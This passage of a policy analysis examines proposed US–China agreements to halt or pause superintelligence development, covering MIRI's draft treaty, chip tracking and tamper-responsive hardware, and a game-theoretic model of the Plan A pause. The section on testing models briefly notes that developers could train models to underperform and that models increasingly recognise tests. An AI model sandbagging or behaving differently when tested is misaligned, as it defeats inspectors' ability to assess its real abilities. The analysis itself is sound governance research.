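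Shared fear therefore makes a ban much more stable, but each side still needs reassurance about the other. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they expect leaders to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

The arguments for a ban are also in some tension over how likely the disaster is. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a country which saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence. They think these odds are badly wrong and that theory and evidence point to near-certain death. But most leaders who signed a ban would probably believe the risk was closer to 10%. A risk of that size is a good reason to sign, but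 much weaker protection against the temptation to break the ban later.

Leaders may also disagree about *d*. In the example, a leader who puts it at 1% would break the ban even if the rival were certain to keep it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the reasonable answer that an isolated sceptical leader probably wouldn't risk defying a united group of great powers, all ready to use force. That applies to a small country, but it doesn't help much if the sceptic leads the United States or China, because the coalition would then have lost one of the two members it depends on.

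The longer a ban lasts, the more likely it is that some leader will dismiss the danger. If the two countries have ten leaders between them over thirty years, and each has a 5% chance of dismissing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. An independent scientific body could help keep later leaders convinced, but a long ban might also make the danger seem less real, since nobody would have seen it.

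Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. This is better evidence that fear of death deters using a weapon than that it deters building one. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb despite sanctions, and an AI treaty would have to prevent the building itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear weapons also spread to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By their own standard, a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every such case.

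### Could governments agree to it?

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) responds that policies often lack political support until they suddenly gain it, perhaps after a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public pressure.

In the meantime, Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries move in stages. They would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and begin tracking AI chips. In the second stage, their officials would set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before bringing the full agreement into force. After that,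 the world would use the time to work on alignment and other problems, and finally build superintelligence safely.

The early steps are cheap and would be useful even if nothing followed. But they leave each side free to race while the number of chips keeps growing. Delay could also make the draft's main rules inadequate. The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, which Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. If later models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

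Support for a halt in general is much easier to find than support for this text. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, members of both houses of the US Congress have asked for concrete proposals, though that doesn't mean they endorse this one. Scher and colleagues presented the plan to researchers in 2026 at a conference on safe and ethical AI.

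*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control doesn't suit AI of roughly human ability, and suggests other models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. Some researchers who share MIRI's fears support a rival proposal called Plan A. They worry that a halt lasting decades would break down, and that a ban on AI research would hold back the safety work it is meant to make time for.

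### Who would hold the power

To enforce the draft, governments would need registers of chips, oversight of training and a way to track AI researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues agree that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but a reader who expects it to take fifty years could reasonably object to decades of surveillance.

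Other countries would also lose power to the United States and China, which could each veto the technical body's decisions and could together amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Other members could only make recommendations. India, which might demand a Security Council veto before accepting nuclear abolition, would have a similar complaint here. Scher and colleagues leave room for more countries on the council and expect access to AI chips to attract members. They think a small council can act faster, which is probably true, but a small council also gives other countries less reason to trust that the United States and China will apply the rules to themselves.

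### The risk of war

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. Rivals have formed such alliances before, most famously against Nazi Germany. But that enemy was outside the alliance, whereas the states most able to build a superintelligence would lead the coalition.

Critics can fairly worry that the draft would make preventive attacks more common. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would consider such attacks anyway once they understood the danger. They argue that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and help prevent misuse, while inspections and talks would give governments other options. This is a good argument if a frightened government would otherwise have to guess what its rival is doing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, arguing that saving humanity could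 justify even a war if a country that refused to stop chose to escalate.

The limits on force have gaps, though. Any unauthorised training above the treaty's training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the model would be no more capable than one already on sale. A strike must be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker is the first to judge whether it is. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can block the council from ruling against it afterwards.

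The draft's legal basis for such strikes is Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and most lawyers would struggle to argue that the clause covers it. Members could agree to overlook this, but a country that had never signed could reasonably call the strike aggression and ask its allies for help.

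## Checking and limiting AI chips: can capacity be kept but made unusable?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government could expel the inspectors and use the chips on its own soil for a breakout. Some researchers therefore want to build checks into the chips, so that a chip either produces a trustworthy record of its work or can't run banned work. A country could then keep its chips for medicine and business but couldn't easily use them to break a ban. These built-in checks are still at the design stage, and the simpler checks that inspectors might use in the meantime vary widely in readiness.

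### Why chips are the usual target

AI progress depends mainly on compute, data and algorithms (the methods used to train and run models). A spy can carry data or algorithms out of a building on a memory stick, but a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power and cooling equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases its plans on compute because it is physical and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms.

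Advanced chips also come from very few companies. TSMC makes most advanced logic chips and dominates the process that joins them to their memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

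### Finding the chips

The simplest way to locate chips is to send inspectors to count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit declared data centres, record the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could start as soon as governments agreed. But a rival would learn where the data centres are and how many chips each holds, which would also help anyone planning an attack.

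A chip could instead report its own location. Servers in known places would send it messages and time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The rival would learn only the chip's rough location, and nobody would have to enter the building. But the chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could send false replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

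Neither method finds chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one place and each matched an Nvidia H100, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Governments would have better records than Epoch, but also more reason to hide chips.

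Satellite images can help outsiders find the largest data centres. A program that searches these images found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to run 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller sites, though the sample had only four. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them. If a government is hiding them, outsiders can't rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

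How much a hidden cluster of chips matters depends on how much training computation the agreement allows. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the training limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The same cluster could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A stricter limit prohibits a larger number of dangerous projects, but inspectors have to find much smaller clusters to enforce it.

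Inspectors could therefore be very confident about declared chips, fairly confident about new ones, and much less confident about chips that an owner hid before the agreement began. If inspectors track new production well, the hidden stock can't grow, and its chips will gradually wear out.

### Showing that chips aren't training a banned model

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records all its work and then shows that too little computing time remains for a banned training run.

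Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 3.6 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the owner must account for at least 92% of the chip-hours. If the run could be spread over a year, the owner would have to account for more than 99.3% of that year's chip-hours. If a new training method also cut the computation needed to a tenth, the figure would rise to 99.94%.

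Inspectors also have to check that the records are true, which they can do by rerunning a random sample of the work and comparing the results. If false records cover 200 blocks of work and inspectors rerun 1% of all blocks, they have an 87% chance of picking at least one false block. But rerunning work requires the owner's code and data, so it would have to happen on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

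Harack and his colleagues propose a data centre that both governments would oversee, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains how it would work. While the owner's chips do their normal work, they also produce a digital fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the data. Later, the owner brings the data to the shared centre, where computers check it against the fingerprint, run tests and release only the result, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit.

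This is still only a design, but it would largely avoid the trade-off between transparency and security, because the rival would see the result but not the code. Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can split a training run across distant sites with little loss. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic, saying that this kind of verification "appears difficult" because a well-resourced government would be trying to defeat it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some on other equipment and some that rely on people, such as whistle-blowers. A cheat would have to defeat all the layers at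 once, which is easier if one flaw affects several.

A cruder method, which could be ready sooner, is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The owner could still run existing models, since chips that answer users' questions send out only text. But the owner couldn't efficiently train a large model, because the chips training it must constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

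But a single group of 128 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. The method therefore suits a ban on very large training runs better than it suits the MIRI draft. It would also work less well if researchers found ways to train models over slow connections.

### Confirming that model tests are genuine

Governments may also want to test each other's models, for example to check that AI abilities haven't improved during a ban. The tester must know that it is testing the right model, while the owner wants to keep the model secret. The tester may also want to keep the test secret, because a test for dangerous knowledge of biological weapons might contain some of that knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train a model to pass it.

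Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden. A model's owner and a tester can both inspect the testing code, run it on the model without showing the model to the tester, and receive the scores. They can also compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of the version the owner uses.

Harack describes a demonstration of this kind of exchange by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. It showed that organisations could inspect code together and run it on one another's private data without revealing the data. This is good evidence that the method works between willing partners, but much weaker evidence that it would work between hostile governments, because companies developed confidential computing for commercial use and Harack thinks it might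 be foolhardy to bet that the United States or China couldn't break it.

Inspectors may learn little about what a model can do, even from a secure test. A low score could mean that the model lacks an ability, that the test was poor or that the developer trained the model to underperform. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that models are also increasingly able to recognise tests. Inspectors could be fairly sure which model produced a score, at least if the parties don't try to break the hardware, but they couldn't rule out hidden abilities or a better model that the owner keeps elsewhere.

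### Chips that won't run banned work

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious solution in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second, smaller processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped the chip's secret keys. The mechanism could also destroy the chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

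Governments could use these chips either to verify compliance or to enforce it. In a verification-only agreement, the owner could run anything, but the second processor would produce signed records that the owner couldn't forge. If the owner refused to share them, other governments would treat that as a violation. In an agreement with enforced rules, the chip wouldn't run banned work. Several governments would have to sign any change to the rules, and a chip might stop working if it went, say, three months without a signed update.

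If the chips enforced the rules, a government that expelled the inspectors would have to defeat the chips' protections or make new chips before it could start a banned training run.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish chip cases that show signs of tampering from cases that respond to it. Signs of tampering may deter an owner who wants to avoid exposure, but they won't stop a government that has decided to cheat openly. To stop that government, the case must disable the chip before anyone can remove the restrictions on it. Companies already sell small security devices with cases that respond to tampering. Nobody has publicly broken the best current ones, although someone did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think governments can probably defeat the best cases available today, but they can't estimate the cost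 per chip.

How useful the restrictions are depends largely on how hard they are to remove. A government with 200 technicians working at any given time, day and night, could unlock 100,000 chips in three weeks if each took an hour, but would need almost ten years if each took a week. A software flaw that worked remotely might unlock every chip at once. A government that has held the chips for years could also practise on a few in secret, then expel the inspectors and unlock the rest quickly. Random inspections, cameras and records of when each chip was switched off would make practising riskier, but they wouldn't help after the inspectors had gone.

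The owner of restricted chips therefore keeps the chips, the power supply and the experts, and gives up only the ability to use them immediately. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal also worked by adding delay, but American officials could estimate that delay from the known performance of centrifuges. Nobody can make a similar estimate for restricted chips, because the delay depends on flaws that may be undiscovered or known only to the cheat.

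Older chips and new factories offer other ways around the restrictions. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protections would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the new chips. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably design and test one version of the protections for existing chips in less than two years. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country that makes chips could also start producing unrestricted ones again. Inspectors would probably notice a large change at a chip factory, which would at least give others time to respond.

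All the claims about enforced rules come from designs and experience with simpler devices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the enforcement systems as "conceptual hardware modules". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 chip-based methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are still in research and development. These include meters on the chip, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of enforced rules is possible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

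### Whether locked chips would make a ban safer

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that verification alone may be safer than enforced rules, because enforced restrictions also bind the victim of cheating.

Suppose one country secretly finds a flaw and can unlock all its chips in a day. Its rival notices after a month but needs six more months to unlock its own, so the cheat has a lead of about seven months. In a verification-only agreement, the rival could start using its chips as soon as it noticed, so the lead would be only one month. Schell's 1984 plan let countries keep the ability to rebuild their weapons for the same reason.

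The length of the cheat's lead can determine whether cheating is better than complying. Suppose each country values the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, losing it at 0 and a catastrophe at −1, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a short lead gives the cheat a 75% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.91, slightly less than complying. If a long lead raises that chance to 95%, cheating is worth 1.18. In Aarne and Petrie's own model, an agreement could also be stable with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning for the first to cheat. But such results depend heavily on how much leaders want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is better than complying in this example even with the short lead.

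Aarne and Petrie make an exception for the case where a country could gain a decisive advantage before others had time to respond. The ability to respond in kind would then be useless, and enforced rules would be safer. They consider this case implausible for now, because the country might have to gain its advantage within hours of the first violation.

A second exception matters more for the MIRI draft. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, the victim of cheating can't protect itself by racing too, so it loses little if its own chips stay locked. Enforced rules on both sides then make more sense, even though one side might escape them first. The best kind of chip depends on whether governments mainly fear a rival building superintelligence or anyone building it, themselves included.

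Governments would also have to trust the chips. China might suspect that American designers had hidden a way to switch off Chinese data centres, and the United States might worry about parts made in China. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the designs, stationing inspectors in the factories and putting one side's sealed case inside the other's. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. Sampling one in every 1,000 would give them a 99% chance of picking at least one chip from a faulty batch of 5,000, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. This would be reasonable protection against a plot to train a large model, which requires many chips, but poor protection against the theft of a finished model, because breaking into a single chip that holds a copy might be enough.

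### Why better algorithms weaken limits on compute

Even perfect control of large data centres might not be enough, because better training methods keep reducing how many chips a project needs. Suppose training a dangerous model in a reasonable time takes 100,000 chips today. At the yearly rate of improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, it would take 10,000 chips after about two years and 1,000 after about four. By then, the project would be too small for satellites to find reliably. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known chips does.

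Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help those who have more chips, so the leading developers stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against whatever others build. An agreement then only has to control the most advanced models of the day. This is a good answer for an agreement that manages AI progress, but not for one that halts it, because lawful developers would stop advancing and a secret project that kept improving its methods could eventually overtake them.

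The MIRI draft deals with this by restricting research as well as compute. Scher lists 28 methods inspectors could use to enforce such restrictions, from whistle-blower rewards to automatic checks of computer code. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing capacity equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. The draft wouldn't require owners to register a cluster that small.

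Small experiments aren't always enough, however. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and some of the most important advances produce their full benefit only in large models. A secret research group would therefore be tempted to try its methods on a large, declared cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors review the training code used on those clusters for methods that were unknown before the ban. Software could do most of this and report only suspected violations, so companies wouldn't have to show all their code to foreign inspectors. The review wouldn't catch a group that used only hidden chips.

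A secret project could also be exposed by the people who work on it. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers may be relevant to frontier AI, and he considers whistle-blowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret groups. Governments could start using both immediately, whereas many of the checks on chip use need years of development. They could also reward informers and offer them and their families asylum. But Scher acknowledges that inspectors who monitor researchers' computers and question them about their work could easily become a tool of political repression.

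Even an imperfect research ban could greatly slow progress. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold reduction in the computation needed would take between 21 and 210 years instead of two. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the least committed researchers would tend to stop first, and those who carried on might pursue the most promising ideas.

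Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project today needs experts who might reveal it, but one that used AI systems for the research would need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. Laws and whistle-blowers would then slow such a project much less, and a research ban would depend mainly on finding hidden chips.

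## A US-China pause that leaves both sides their computing power

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American research non-profit, published Plan A, an alternative to MIRI's proposed decades-long halt. The United States and China would slow AI development, stop it for five years and then resume it, while keeping their chips and data centres throughout. In November the economist Li Gan used a mathematical model to test this kind of pause. He found that if the number of chips keeps growing, an agreement that both countries initially want to keep can later fail, even if neither has cheated.

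### What Plan A proposes

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the plan's authors give it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

Gan (2026) sets out the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts, they pause frontier development, and in 2040 they restart it. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that the two governments would jointly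 control new chips.

Even in the slow years before the pause, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the Kokotajlo interview. A cap-and-trade scheme for compute would prevent even faster growth. The summary also describes two safeguards that MIRI's draft considered but left out: switches for disabling the other country's chips, and data centres in third countries.

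Under the pause, each country would give up only the right to train stronger models. It would keep its existing AI, its researchers, its army and most of its rebuilding capacity. Inspectors would look for cheating, and if they found any, the other side could restart its own development or disable the cheater's chips. Gan's model covers restarting development, a response close to the weaponless deterrence that Schell proposed in 1984.

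### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes the follower longer than six months.

Suppose the follower's own research moves it forward 1 unit a month, and diffusion adds 3.9 units a month at first. It covers 4.9 units a month, so a six-month lead is about 29 units. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, here 3.9/29.4, or about 13%. If *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *δ* the share that diffusion closes and *G* the gap, the time to catch up is

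ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* = ln(4.9)/0.133 ≈ 12 months.

That simple version assumes that research moves at a constant speed. In the full version, research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows, and Gan chooses the numbers so that the catch-up time is still 12 months. With those numbers, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

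Suppose both countries pause and comply. The gap between their models stays the same while their stocks of chips grow. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would therefore do research twice as fast as on the first day, and would need 8.61 months to catch the paused leader instead of 12. If it started after two years, it would need 5.74 months.

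The leader has that catch-up time to respond, minus any time it needs to restart its own development. Powell's rising state grows visibly stronger, whereas in this pause neither country's AI improves. But the speed at which either could break out increases, and a government that watched only the gap between the two countries' best models would miss that change.

### Four payoffs

To find when the pause stops being worth keeping, Gan assigns each country a value for every outcome. Survival is worth 1. Control over what happens after the AI race is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly if neither gets ahead. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

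| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the other doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other does, as in the simple game described earlier. In the last two rows, a country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is believable.

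### How much monitoring deters, and how much countries would buy

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. If the response window is *w* months, the chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A cheat that escapes gets 3.2, and one that inspectors catch goes back to the race and gets 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

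2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*).

So e^(−*mw*) can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which means *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. With 12 months to respond, *m* must be at least 0.0319, and with 6 months, at least twice that.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m* in the example. A country gains 1.5 from cooperation compared with a race, since 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and it won't pay more than it gains. So *m* can't go above 1.5/27 = 0.0556, about one discovery every 18 months. The two limits meet when

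*w* = 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Monitoring can be strong enough to deter cheating without being too burdensome to accept if and only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Cost to each country | Cooperation after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
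| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18 cooperation is still slightly better than a race, which is worth 1.0, but it becomes worse at month 18.9 and is clearly worse by month 24. Inspectors could still deter cheating after month 18.9, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed even before month 18.9. If each country expects the other to race, racing is the best choice for both, with or without inspectors. Gan shows only that an agreement could hold, and for how long.

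### Why a 32% chance of detection can be enough

Inspectors would need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time to deter it, because a side that cheats has more to lose than to gain. Its payoff would rise by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2, if it escaped notice, but fall by 1.5, to 1.0, if it were caught. With a 32% chance of being caught, the expected gain (68% of 0.7) and the expected loss (32% of 1.5) roughly cancel out.

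On the same figures, a country that attempted a breakout would succeed 68% of the time, so the pause depends on deterring both sides from trying. A leader might still try if he wanted control more than the model assumes, or if he thought his agencies could hide the work unusually well.

A government that wanted real protection against such a leader would have to give up far more. Cutting the success rate to 10% with a 12-month window would require *m* = ln(10)/12 = 0.192. Each country would then give up 5.2, when the whole gain from cooperation is 1.5. Even if both gave up as much as they were willing to, a breakout on the first day of the pause, when the window is longest, would succeed about half the time.

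This gap matters more for AI than for missiles. When inspectors missed Soviet or Russian violations, the United States still had thousands of warheads. If a single successful breakout could produce a dangerous superintelligence or a decisive strategic advantage, most governments would want a failure rate much lower than 68%, however unlikely an attempt seemed.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the example to see how long an agreement could last under other conditions.

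| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never holds |
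| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 3.45 months. The pause in Gan's example lasts three years, and from month 31.8 on, too little of it remains for a breakout to succeed before the planned restart. Plan A's pause would last five years. Extending Gan's equations to that length puts the limit for half-cost monitoring at roughly month 37, still almost two years short of the pause's end. By the end of the fourth year, the follower would need only about two months to catch up.

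The leader would have to stay ready to restart because, on these figures, each month it spends reassembling its teams or getting political approval shortens the agreement by four months. A country that dismissed its AI researchers during the pause to show good faith would make the pause harder to sustain.

Joint safety research works differently. The follower would promise to do as much of it as the leader, and inspectors would check this along with the pause. In the model, this reduces the risk of catastrophe when both comply and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. If the 10% risk falls to 6.8%, cooperation is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting, both countries will pay slightly more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The size of the risk reduction is only illustrative. Gan simulated a pause in which the risk fell by about a third,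 from 2.3% to 1.6%, and applied the same proportion to the 10% he had chosen for the game.

The window is shorter when the rivals are more equal. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader depends on its own research, which doesn't run out as the gap narrows. It would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the normal price, no agreement could start. At half that price, one could, because 4.4 months exceeds the required 3.45, but by the same equations it would have only about five months before the window became too short.

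If both countries have equally good AI, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day it does so, and whether an agreement can work depends on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. No agreement can work if six months is enough, while cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. An agreement between equals would be harder to protect, though it might be easier to reach, as supporters of a pause sometimes argue, because the United States and China would each expect the same terms.

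### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody measured the four payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and he also chose the monitoring price of 27, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The firmer result is that the response window keeps shrinking and eventually becomes too short if compute keeps growing and everything else stays the same. Doubling the time AI takes to get from automating programmers to surpassing top experts only moves the date from month 18.9 to 19.1, but changing the monitoring price or the growth of compute moves it a lot.

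The agreement can fail if the risk of catastrophe is either too high or too low. Gan's simulation of a full-speed race gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the 40% he uses in the game. At 80%, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting is worth at least 0, so a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused. The rival would therefore not believe a threat to restart, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan assumes a much lower risk, 28% for a race, the threat is believable from the start, but countries gain so little by avoiding a race that the agreement fails almost immediately.

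MIRI's writers put the danger far higher than 40%, which is one reason their draft relies on force instead of a threat to restart.

It is also unclear what a follower would gain from a successful breakout. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the top-expert level first, in month 39.6. The follower had relied on diffusion, and once it is ahead it has nobody to learn from. Gan acknowledges that the breakout helps it only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or for threats, before the leader overtakes it again.

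The model's price of monitoring covers only the resources spent on inspections. It leaves out Coe and Vaynman's main worry, that inspections expose secrets an enemy can use. If each unit of monitoring also damaged a country's security, agreement would be impossible from the first day once the total price, including that damage, passed 47 per unit. Damage worth about three quarters of what the inspections cost would be enough. That damage might be small if data centres could report on their work without revealing it. The model also leaves out false alarms, each of which could restart the race.

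Finally, Gan's example freezes AI when it can automate programming, whereas Plan A would freeze it when it is close to top-expert ability. In the model, the same chips do research ten times as fast at that later stage. A secret project under Plan A would have excellent AI researchers from the start, so the example's months can't be reliably converted into months under Plan A.

### Would capping the number of chips stop the clock?

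The window shrinks because compute grows, so the obvious remedy is to stop that growth. Gan's proof that the window must eventually close applies only when the follower's research capacity keeps rising. By the same equations, if both countries' chips stayed at their first-day level, a cheating follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it started cheating on the first day or five years later. As far as compute is concerned, an agreement worth keeping at the start would stay worth keeping.

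A partial cap would also make cooperation last much longer. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, cooperation would last until about month 42. Gan reports that if it doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. At his normal rate of doubling every six months, a five-year pause would end with about a thousand times as many chips as it began with, which suggests that any serious plan would need some limit on production.

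MIRI's draft allows for such a cap on chips, and the small number of chip factories would make it easier to enforce than most AI rules. But it would have to cover both countries and their suppliers, and it would hold back the medical and commercial uses that make people willing to tolerate a pause. Better training methods would also undermine a cap. At the rate of improvement in MIRI's draft, a fixed stock of chips would become about three times as useful every year, close to the fourfold yearly growth in Gan's example. If better methods are counted as extra chips, cooperation would end at about month 25 even with no new chips. A cap would therefore prevent that only if the ban on research also works.

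Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives a second reason to limit chips. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one today. How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous a race would be without the extra chips. If an uncontrolled race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But if limited compute would otherwise have kept AI from improving explosively, and the risk was 10%, the extra chips could raise it a great deal.

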